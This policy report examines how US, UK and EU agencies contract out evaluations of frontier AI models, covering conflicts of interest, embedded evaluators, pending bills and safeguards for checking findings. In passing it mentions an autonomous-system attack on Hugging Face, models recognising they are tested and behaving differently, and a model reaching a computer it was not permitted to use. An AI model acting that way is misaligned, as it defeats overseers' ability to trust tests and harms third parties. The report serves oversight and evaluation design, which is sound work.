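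Five organizations won agreements that August. GovContractFinder's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES* (2025) lists Battelle, Deloitte and Frontier Design Group among them. Signature Science (2025) announced its own agreement, and the fifth went to SecureBio, which studies biological threats. The agreements set terms for future orders, up to $3 million, but did not commit CAISI to buying anything. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* records one order, placed with SecureBio in October 2025 for about $331,800.

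### The UK's contracts

The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Four of its contracts from 2024 and 2025 were worth about £8 million in total:

| Contractor | Period | Value | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | February to April 2024 | £293,151 | Cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice |
| Pattern Labs | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,000 | Planning and designing tests of dangerous cyber capabilities, and advising on their use |
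| Smarter Society | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million | Administering a fund for outside evaluations |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Awarded July 2025 | £5 million | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities |

Pattern Labs, a security company, got its first contract by direct award, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's online register. Its second contract gave it more influence. The company was to produce a comprehensive set of evaluations, justify why the set was comprehensive and each evaluation robust, and give feedback on other evaluations that the department produced (Contracts Finder, 2024). It therefore designed the tests and wrote the argument that they covered the right dangers. The institute could reject that argument, but to do so it needed someone on staff who knew as much about cyberattacks as Pattern Labs did.

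The institute set up its evaluation fund to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (Contracts Finder, 2025). It hired Smarter Society to administer the fund, which put another organization between the institute and the people writing the tests.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, beat 17 other bidders for the largest contract. Quality counted for 70 percent of the score and price for 20 percent. According to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the work was to help "key decision-makers" with security risks, their impact and how to reduce them. The contract's final value was double the initial estimate of £2.5 million.

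### The EU's tender and its legal powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, put €9.08 million of work out to tender in six lots. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists five lots for particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

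The sixth lot funds software for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Contractors on the other five lots model the risks, build evaluation tools, write a reference procedure and reporting template, and monitor new developments.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI Staff's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Over three years, the six organizations will produce risk scenarios and thresholds, test models by trying to make them misbehave, and brief the Commission. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026) says its work includes supplying ready-made tests, writing new ones and comparing models' scores with those of human experts.

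The AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and the UK institute lack. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

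The tender cites both articles, so contractors' work could contribute to a decision to take a model off the European market. The Commission would still make that decision. It is unclear from the consortium's announcements whether the Commission will formally appoint consortium members as experts under Article 92 or only use their tools and advice.

### What governments contract out

Contractors can do four kinds of work on an AI evaluation: build the test, run it, interpret the results and advise the government on how to respond. Building a biological test means writing the questions and deciding what counts as a right answer. Running it means giving the questions to a model, often with tools and repeated attempts, and recording the answers. Interpreting the results means judging whether a score shows that the model could help a real attacker. A contractor might then advise the government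 that the developer should add a safeguard or delay release.

| Work | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the test | Staff and contractors | Contractors do some of it | Contractors do some of it |
| Running it | Staff; no known contract for it | Probably part of Rethink Priorities' contract | Contractors test models |
| Interpreting results | Staff; no known contract for it | Pattern Labs advised on using its tests | Contractors propose thresholds and assess models |
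| Advising on action | No known contract for it | Rethink Priorities supports decisions on reducing risks | Contractors brief the Commission on risks and ways to reduce them |

Governments most clearly outsource the building of tests. This is riskier than it may look, because a mistake in building a test can carry through everything that follows, even if staff read the questions and run the test themselves. Suppose a contractor sets the danger threshold at the average score of human virologists, but recruits virologists who answer questions outside their specialty. Their poor scores would set the threshold too low, making a model look more dangerous than it is. If the questions instead cover only textbook knowledge and omit laboratory troubleshooting, a model that is very good at troubleshooting could look safe. Staff could run either test perfectly, read the score correctly and still reach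 the wrong conclusion. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds got through certification in much the same way.

Advice about what action to take is the hardest to classify. Briefing officials on possible safeguards is quite different from recommending that they block a particular model, but the UK and EU descriptions are broad enough to include either.

None of these contract notices or announcements names an official who accepts findings on the government's behalf. Such an official may still exist, since procurement notices rarely describe how a department makes decisions. CAISI's staff write reports, briefings and memos for others in government, and someone presumably approves them. But the public cannot learn from these documents who accepted a particular finding, whereas an airliner's type certificate at least shows that the FAA made a decision.

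### Evaluators with government and developer clients

Some contractors also evaluate models for the companies that make them. In a response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed Pattern Labs among the outside organizations that tested its o3 model before release. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, two months before Pattern Labs' second UK contract ended. Pattern Labs was therefore advising the British government on how to test models while it was helping OpenAI test one.

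SecureBio works for CAISI and the EU AI Office, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists it as one of the company's evaluators. If SecureBio's method for judging biological risk had a flaw, two governments and Anthropic could all make the same mistake while appearing to confirm one another's results.

Governments have good reasons to hire these organizations anyway. An evaluator who has worked with unreleased models knows more about how they fail, and a rule against hiring anyone with developer clients would exclude much of the available expertise. There is no public evidence that any of these contractors has falsified a finding or favored a client, but having developers as clients could give them an incentive to do so, which conflict-of-interest rules can limit.

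An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still have an incentive to please them. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from frontier models (the most capable ones), takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free usage. METR has evaluated several Chinese models without their developers' help because anyone can download them. It would need OpenAI's help to evaluate an unreleased OpenAI model, and a developer that it displeases could withdraw that kind of access.

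### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, a series of incidents prompted developers to begin letting evaluators work inside their companies. One was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it sells evaluation expertise, but the argument is sound for any model that a developer uses internally before release.

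Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

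OpenAI followed a month later with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published more of its terms. Its staff have six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to assess the company's tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. It covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information," a much wider category than Anthropic can ask to redact. Transluce also cannot publish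 results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

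The critics have the better case on access, and Transluce itself says that its terms are not comparable to an employee's. An evaluator at Boeing who could read only documents the company selected and speak only to approved engineers might never have learned about the 10-second simulator result. But these are early trials, and METR has a right to comment on redactions that Boeing's representatives lacked. Developers also controlled disclosure in an earlier METR exercise by approving which non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

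OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadline is part of an accord with the White House that Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes as nonbinding. Because the companies will hire the auditors, a government that relied on the auditors' reports would be in a position closer to the FDA's with CROs than to CAISI's with SecureBio.

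### How well the aviation and drug cases fit

The clearest difference from aviation and drug testing is that the government pays the evaluators. Neither SecureBio nor Rethink Priorities needs a developer's approval to keep its government contract. The Gujarat trial suggests this should help, but auditors there were also assigned at random and had their measurements repeated, and none of the public AI contracts mentions either practice. A contractor can also have reasons to please the agency that hired it. The agency may prefer alarming results if it wants to show that its tests matter, or reassuring results if it has good relations with developers.

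Most American and British findings are also advisory. No law makes a developer pass a CAISI test before selling a model, and NIST describes companies' participation as voluntary. In practice, companies may have less choice. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the administration's approach as approval before release in all but law. A developer that wants government contracts or goodwill might wait for approval even if nobody could legally stop the release.

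Developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, which gives them leverage that Boeing lacked. Boeing needed the FAA's certificate to sell the MAX, but a developer can decline to share a model with CAISI, or share it too late for a thorough test. CAISI therefore has a reason to avoid demands that might end the relationship. The AI Office is in a stronger position because Article 92 lets it require access.

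The FAA's staffing problem is more likely to carry over to AI agencies, because they compete for specialists with some of the richest companies in the world. In September 2026 all six of CAISI's teams were listed as not hiring, but this is weak evidence of a shortage because the teams may have been full. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, warned in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that EU member states were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry.

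Qualified outside testers also seem scarce, since SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research appear repeatedly on the lists of a few governments and developers. The UK's largest contract drew 18 bids, which suggests a larger supply, but it's unclear how many of the bidders could have done the work well.

Secrecy makes outside checking difficult in all three fields, so few people can notice a mistake. The FDA redacted the names of suspect studies, and CAISI tests some models in classified settings. Secrecy is easier to justify in AI testing, because a published biological test could help an attacker or let developers train their models on the answers.

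Boeing redesigned MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of the system, and AI models change more often than airplanes do. OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of o3 as well as candidates for release, so a result could apply to a version that OpenAI never released. Similarly, CAISI's tests of models with weakened safeguards show what a model could do if its safeguards failed, not how well they work in the released version.

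Unlike aircraft and drugs, an AI model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, as one reason to distrust tests of the final version. Even an honest, competent and well-paid evaluator could record everything a model did during testing and still be wrong about what it would do in ordinary use.

### What the pending US bills would change

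By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give AI evaluations legal force. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

| Bill | Who would test | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block release |
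| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would require testing both before a company uses a model internally and before release, and would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Companies could also face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

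Mistakes in either direction matter more when a finding can block a model. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5 percent of the time. On average, the regulator would correctly block 0.9 models a year and wrongly block 0.95, so slightly more than half of the blocked models would be safe. It would also approve one dangerous model every ten years. When a finding is advisory, an official who doubts it can ask for more tests while the developer decides what to do. Under a licensing law, a developer loses sales if its model is wrongly blocked and can point to the government's approval if its model is wrongly approved.

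Giving test results legal force would also put more pressure on evaluators. A developer whose release depends on one test would have a reason to influence how evaluators see its model, as Boeing did with MCAS. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private verification organizations. If developers chose and paid these organizations, government AI testing would lose its main current advantage over FDA drug testing.

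The power to block or approve models would improve accountability as well, because someone would have to make each decision, and a company could challenge it more easily than a confidential report. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could make it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility by pointing to a government test its model had passed.

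Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. The first orders would probably have to rely on the tests, staff and contractors the government already has.

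## Safeguards before testing: what to delegate, to whom and on what terms

A government AI testing program can settle many questions of responsibility in its rules and contracts before anyone tests a model. Each safeguard in the table addresses a failure in the MAX or drug-testing cases. Those marked "inferred" are based on the two cases, not on an AI rule or a published proposal.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Status for AI testing |
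|---|---|---|
| A list of findings that government staff must make | The FAA kept the MCAS findings at first, then delegated them | Inferred; US purchasing rules cover part of it |
| Written reasons from a named official for handing one over | Boeing's required records did not cover the FAA's reasons for delegating | Inferred |
| Staff who can question a result | The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments | US rules require official control over contracts; a minimum number of staff is inferred |
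| Government selection and payment | Boeing paid its representatives; sponsors chose and paid CROs | Adopted in the US, UK and EU |
| Disclosure of ties to developers | The same | Adopted in the EU for appointed experts; proposed more widely |
| Recusal and rotation | The same | Proposed |
| A duty to report concerns outside the contracted question | Boeing's representatives had no specific duty to report concerns | Inferred |
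| Direct contact and protection from retaliation | Boeing managers stood between representatives and the FAA; some representatives feared reprisals | Partly adopted in the UK and US; wider protection proposed |
| Notice of changes after a test | Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the MCAS redesign | Proposed |

### Findings that government staff must make

A program can pay a contractor to write and run a test but reach the important conclusions itself. For biological risk, it might reserve four findings for its own staff: that the test measures the right ability, that the danger threshold is set correctly, that the model falls above or below it, and that the evidence is good enough to send to other agencies. A contractor could supply analysis for all four, but an official would have to reach each conclusion and record why.

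The FAA at first kept the MCAS findings for itself but later delegated them. An AI program that reserves a finding therefore also needs a rule for delegating it later. The rule would require a named official to record the reasons for delegating, what had changed since the program reserved the finding, and who had confirmed those changes. Under this rule, the FAA engineer who recommended delegating MCAS would have had to ask whether the system had changed since he reviewed it.

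The form itself might take an hour. Keeping the findings with the regulator takes longer, because a report may have to wait until the right specialist is free.

The strongest objection to such lists is that people write them around the dangers they already expect. An FAA list of the MAX's main risks might well have left MCAS out. An AI program could reduce this risk by listing the tasks contractors may do and doing everything else itself. This would be impractical for an agency that oversees 1,600 manufacturers, but it may be manageable for one that evaluates a few dozen models.

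### The American limit on contracting out

American agencies already work under a narrower limit. Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, bans the use of contracts for "inherently governmental functions." These are functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them, in the definition that the Congressional Research Service (2011) quotes from government policy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) gives examples of what contractors may and may not do:

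| Only government staff | Contractors, in general |
|---|---|
| Deciding agency policy | Analyzing options for the staff who make policy |
| Approving federal licensing actions and inspections | Providing inspection services |
| Accepting or rejecting a contractor's work | Helping to evaluate another contractor's performance |

A contractor can probably run a biological test for CAISI, because the work resembles an inspection service, and can probably interpret the scores too, if an official decides what to do in response. Neither list mentions a finding that a product is dangerous. But if Congress gave the Commerce Department power to block models, approving a release would be much like approving a license, and the department could not contract that out.

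Before an agency invites bids, a designated official must also determine in writing that the contract includes no inherently governmental function. The agency must repeat the determination whenever it changes the description of the work. The official must consider how far circumstances restrict the "discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability" of the staff who will use the contractor's work. If nobody in an office understands a technical report, the official who receives it has little practical ability to reject it, despite having full legal authority to do so.

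This determination covers the contract but not each finding made under it, so a contract could pass the test in January and staff could be accepting every conclusion unread by December. Written reasons for each handover would address this. The limit also exempts some sources of expert advice, including advisory committees. It would not have stopped the FAA from relying on Boeing, because the FAA delegated under its own statute and did not buy Boeing's services.

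The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has applied a revised version of these rules since January 15, 2026, under *Procurement Memorandum 2026-06* (Bradley, 2025). The revision drops the list of elements required in every purchasing plan but keeps the ban and the written determination. The new text in *FAR Overhaul* makes the agency head or a designee responsible for "effective official control" over contractors' work.

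### Staff who can question a result

To control the work, an agency needs people who understand it. Federal policy calls a function "critical" if an agency needs it to perform and "maintain control of its mission and operations," according to the Congressional Research Service. Telling a good test from a bad one is surely a critical function for an agency that tests AI.

A program could refuse to rely on a contracted test unless two of its own staff can rerun part of it, explain the scoring and identify the most important assumptions. Requiring two people protects the program if one resigns. The UK AI Security Institute's contract with Pattern Labs, which began in September 2024, shows how staff can stay involved in contracted work. The company had to agree its precise requirements with the institute's researchers and then meet one of them every week (Contracts Finder, 2024). According to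 PublicTechnology, it also had to present its methods in a plan during the first month, which gave the institute a chance to challenge them before most of the work was done. However, one researcher who meets the same team every week may come to share its assumptions.

Such staff are expensive. Employing two specialists in each of four risk areas would cost $2 million a year, assuming $250,000 each including overhead. That is about six times the value of CAISI's one known order from SecureBio. The same people could supervise several contracts and run their own tests, so not all of this is the cost of supervision.

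Governments hire contractors partly because they cannot recruit these specialists, so a strict minimum could mean fewer tests. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid result of an evaluation, which could ease this trade-off. A program without the right staff could still buy a test, but it would record the result as the contractor's opinion and make no finding of its own until someone in government could question the result.

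### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The American, British and EU programs already select and pay their own contractors. Taxpayers pay for this, and the main objection is that an evaluator may try to please the agency instead. Assigning evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat trial, would reduce this risk even if only three were qualified, because officials could not choose the one most likely to agree with them.

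The private verification organizations in two of the pending US bills would need a similar separation from developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund that they would have no part in running. The fund's administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. They compare the current market for evaluations to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank denied a top rating by one agency could go to another.

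They also cite the fees that drug companies have paid for FDA reviews since 1992. Those fees are a limited precedent because they fund the agency's review, while the sponsor still chooses and pays whoever produces the data. An AI fund would have to pay for the testing itself to avoid the problem the FDA had with CROs.

### The EU's independence rules

The EU has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules for government evaluators of AI. They apply when the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it must consider:

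- whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer
- the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months
- any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission

The expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer may object to the choice, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. This standard makes it harder for a developer to remove a demanding evaluator. The rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

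The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so none of them automatically disqualifies anyone. Uuk (2026) considered the draft weaker than the rules at comparable EU agencies in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The European Medicines Agency, for example, bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. Uuk also wanted the rules to cover research funding, free computing and advisory roles, and to stop experts from taking a job with a developer until 12 months after an evaluation. The final version added the declaration of interests but not the limit on later jobs.

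The rules leave the Commission considerable discretion. SecureBio, for example, works with both the AI Office and Anthropic. Before appointing SecureBio under Article 92, the Commission would have to consider any contract it had with Anthropic in the past year, but could still appoint it. If SecureBio only supplied tests and advice under its existing contract with the AI Office, the Article 92 rules might not apply at all.

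Evaluators that developers hire come under separate requirements, which the AI Office was still developing in summer 2026. In June it invited specialists to an online workshop, planned for July 15, on the independence and qualifications these evaluators should have (European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)). The invitation expressly excluded the experts the Commission itself appoints.

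Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* sets out three kinds of conflict of interest that US procurement law recognizes for contractors. An evaluator would have impaired objectivity if it judged a client's model. It could create biased ground rules if it wrote the government's test while advising a developer that had to take it. It would have unequal access to information if its government work gave it confidential material that helped it win other business. The government has postponed a rule that would have defined all three in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

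### How strict the rules can be with so few evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to developers' own staff, and every independence rule shrinks it further. They would bar evaluators from assessing any company in which the evaluator or an immediate relative directly holds shares. This seems a reasonable minimum, but it could rule out many candidates, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold such shares.

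Income limits run into the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may find it hard to stay under thresholds of 10 or 15 percent because there are so few frontier developers. If such a limit applied to each client, an evaluator that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17 percent from each, which exceeds even the 15 percent limit. If half its income came from governments or charities instead, each developer's share would fall to about 8 percent.

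Rotation would stop evaluators from growing too close to one developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that nuclear and banking regulators rotate staff or restrict their later jobs for this reason. But a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and a program needs enough people to rotate. If it has too few, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other staff who have not worked at the developer review the findings.

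Uuk wanted stricter rules but would still let evaluators come straight from developers until August 2028 so that the profession could grow. This would bring in people who know how frontier models work, but for several years some evaluators would be judging their recent employers.

A better compromise would be to require full disclosure from everyone but exclude evaluators only from testing models made by developers they have ties to. If four of six qualified evaluators each worked for a different developer last year, excluding all four would leave two evaluators for every model, while excluding each only from its own client's models would leave at least five. An evaluator might still be harsh on its client's competitor, so government staff should know about the tie when they read the result.

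### What testers must report, and to whom

A contracted tester could easily end up in the position of the Boeing representatives who knew about MCAS's problems. Someone hired to measure a model's knowledge of biology might notice that the model seems to recognize when it is being tested, or that it has reached a computer it was not supposed to use. Both observations fall outside what the tester was hired to measure, so the tester could leave them out and still submit an accurate and complete report.

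A program could require contractors to report anything a competent specialist would consider relevant to safety, even if nobody asked about it. Individual testers should also be able to contact a named government specialist without going through their managers. Pattern Labs' team met with the UK institute every week, but the meetings were for progress updates and feedback. A tester who did not attend would have had to rely on a colleague to pass on a concern.

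This duty would produce many false alarms. If a program ran 40 evaluations a year, each evaluation produced five extra reports and each report took two hours to check, checking them would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. That is manageable if the program assigns someone to do it. Otherwise the reports would pile up unread, and the program would have a record of ignoring them.

A more serious objection is that developers, who share models with CAISI voluntarily, might share less if every stray observation could reach the government. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk for evaluators who work inside developers. They propose that serious concerns go first to a senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and to the government only in exceptional cases. That order makes sense when the developer has invited the evaluator in. But a contractor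 working for the government should tell the government first, because government staff will rely on the finding.

Testers also need protection if they speak up. The Commerce Department's purchasing rules still include a federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, that protects contractors' employees from reprisals for disclosing certain information. A tester with an ambiguous result may not know whether the law covers disclosing it, so the contract should make clear that it does.

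That law would not help an evaluation company if a developer withdrew its access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers promise in advance not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and that agreements protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer or their own employer. A program could add these terms to its agreements with developers. Negotiations would then take longer, and the terms could not force a developer to keep hiring an evaluator for its private work.

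### When the model changes after the test

Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding to a particular version of a system and review it whenever the developer releases a new version. This could require a government program to do a lot of retesting. If five developers each updated their main model 12 times a year, and each retest took two weeks of staff time, the program would need 120 weeks of staff time a year. Retesting only after the most important 25% of updates would take 30 weeks.

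Developers would therefore need a list of changes to report. Charnock and colleagues suggest major gains in ability, access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, changes to monitoring or permissions, serious incidents and evidence that a protection has failed. They concede that such triggers are hard to define and often visible only to the developer. Boeing described MCAS as part of an existing system, and an AI developer could similarly call a powerful new tool a minor product feature. A duty to report "any new tool" would be harder to avoid than one to report "significant changes," though it would produce more notices.

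The EU regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the risks from a model change significantly, or if its decision relied on incomplete or misleading information. But someone has to tell the Commission about the change. Congress dealt with this problem in aviation by requiring manufacturers to disclose new information about certain automated systems.

Suppose a contractor tests whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The model answers 48 percent of the questions correctly, and the program's danger threshold is 60 percent. On March 1 a government official accepts the finding that the model scores below the threshold. On March 20 the developer plans to let the model search scientific papers and to loosen the filter that blocks biological questions. In the developer's own test, the version with search scores 66 percent.

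With no duty to report changes, the developer could release the new version without telling anyone. One of the contractor's employees might hear about it while doing private work for the developer, but a confidentiality agreement would prevent them from passing it on. The official would go on believing that the model was below the threshold. With the safeguards in place, the information would move as follows:

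| When | Who must speak | Who must hear | What they must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 20 | The developer's named safety lead | The program's named specialist | Both changes, the new score and the release date |
| Within a day | The program's specialist | The official and the contractor | That the finding covers only the earlier version |
| Within a week | The contractor | The program's specialist | Which parts of the test to repeat |
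| Before anyone relies on the finding again | The official | Every agency that received it | Whether the program will retest, and why |

The program could also learn of the change from the employee who heard about it through private work, but only if both the government's contract and the developer's confidentiality agreement allowed testers to report safety-relevant changes. Developers would probably resist such an exception, so the program should negotiate it before hiring an evaluator that also works for them.

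The developer needs to tell the program about both changes because they affect different findings. Letting the model search papers makes it more capable, so the old score no longer applies. Loosening the filter makes it easier for the public to use whatever ability the model has. CAISI often tests models with reduced or missing safeguards, and such a test would give the same score even if the developer later loosened the filter.

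In the United States, the developer's duty would rest on its voluntary agreement with CAISI. If the developer broke that agreement and nobody else reported the change, the program would have to discover it by testing the released model.

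## Safeguards after testing: checking, signing and correcting findings

After a contractor delivers a result, government staff have to decide whether to rely on it, and someone has to decide whether to publish it. The table follows a result from delivery onward. "Inferred" means the same as in the earlier table of safeguards.

| Step | Who can stop the result | Safeguard | Status for AI testing |
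|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The contractor, by withholding it; the program, by rejecting the work | A right to see the raw records | Inferred |
| Checking | The program's specialists | Repeating a random sample | CAISI repeats some tests; random sampling is inferred |
| Acceptance | The signing official | A signed statement | Inferred |
| Sharing | The program's head; for classified cyber assessments, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Outside assessors with security clearances | Proposed |
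| Publication | The program's head and, in the US, apparently the White House | A recorded reason for withholding a result | Inferred |
| Correction | The signing official, by withdrawing the finding | A public register | Inferred; the FDA publishes something similar |
| Sanctions | The program, by refusing the contractor's later work | Penalties that rise with the misconduct | General contract remedies in use; a graduated scale is inferred |
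| Outside audit | Auditors can recommend withdrawal | Audits of the program itself | In use for government agencies generally |

The US government's AI evaluation center, CAISI, recently stopped publishing its findings. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop, and asked them to let it continue publishing where possible (Budd (2026)). CAISI released one more assessment on July 17, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to NIST (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI had stopped publishing and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

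The White House may have had good security reasons for this decision, but it has not explained it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting secrets or avoiding embarrassment. A program could require whoever blocks a finding to sign a short explanation and keep it on file for auditors, which would take a few minutes.

### How much to recheck

Suppose a contractor asks a model 50 questions about growing a virus and grades the answers, and five of the grades are wrong. An official has staff regrade ten answers chosen at random. They will miss the problem only if all five bad results are among the 40 answers they leave alone. The chance of that is:

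(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31

The official therefore has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one bad result. Rechecking 20 answers raises the chance to 93 percent.

Both figures assume that a recheck always exposes a bad result. The table shows what happens when it doesn't:

| Problem in the 50 results | Chance of finding it with 10 rechecks | With 20 | With all 50 |
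|---|---|---|---|
| Five bad results, always exposed | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Five bad results, each exposed half the time | 42% | 68% | 97% |
| One bad result, always exposed | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| A flaw in the test's design that the recheck repeats | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The right number of rechecks depends on how many grading errors it would take to change the conclusion. If a model gets 24 of 50 answers right (48 percent) and the danger threshold is 30 (60 percent), the contractor would have to mark at least six correct answers wrong to hide a dangerous model. Ten random rechecks would have a 76 percent chance of finding at least one of those six errors. Staff could raise that chance to 97 percent by drawing all ten from the 26 answers marked wrong, since only errors there could hide a dangerous model.

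If the model had answered only ten questions correctly, it would take 20 errors to hide the danger, and ten random rechecks would almost certainly find at least one of them. A program can therefore concentrate its rechecking on scores near the threshold.

Staff should choose the sample after the contractor delivers its work. If they find one bad result, they should recheck all 50, because one error in a small sample is weak evidence of how many remain. A program with several similar tests could also alternate them between staff and the contractor and compare the findings, as the FAA did with Boeing.

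### What a recheck can miss

CAISI already does some checking of this kind. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff ran the model on two standard tests and reproduced the developer's published scores, to rule out setup errors. The matching scores are good evidence that staff ran the model properly, but no evidence that the tests measure anything important, because CAISI and the developer used the same questions.

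A mismatch would not have proved an error either, because test settings can also change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that the developer recommended. Before rechecking a contractor's work, a program therefore has to specify the settings and decide how large a difference it will accept, or the contractor can explain away any disagreement.

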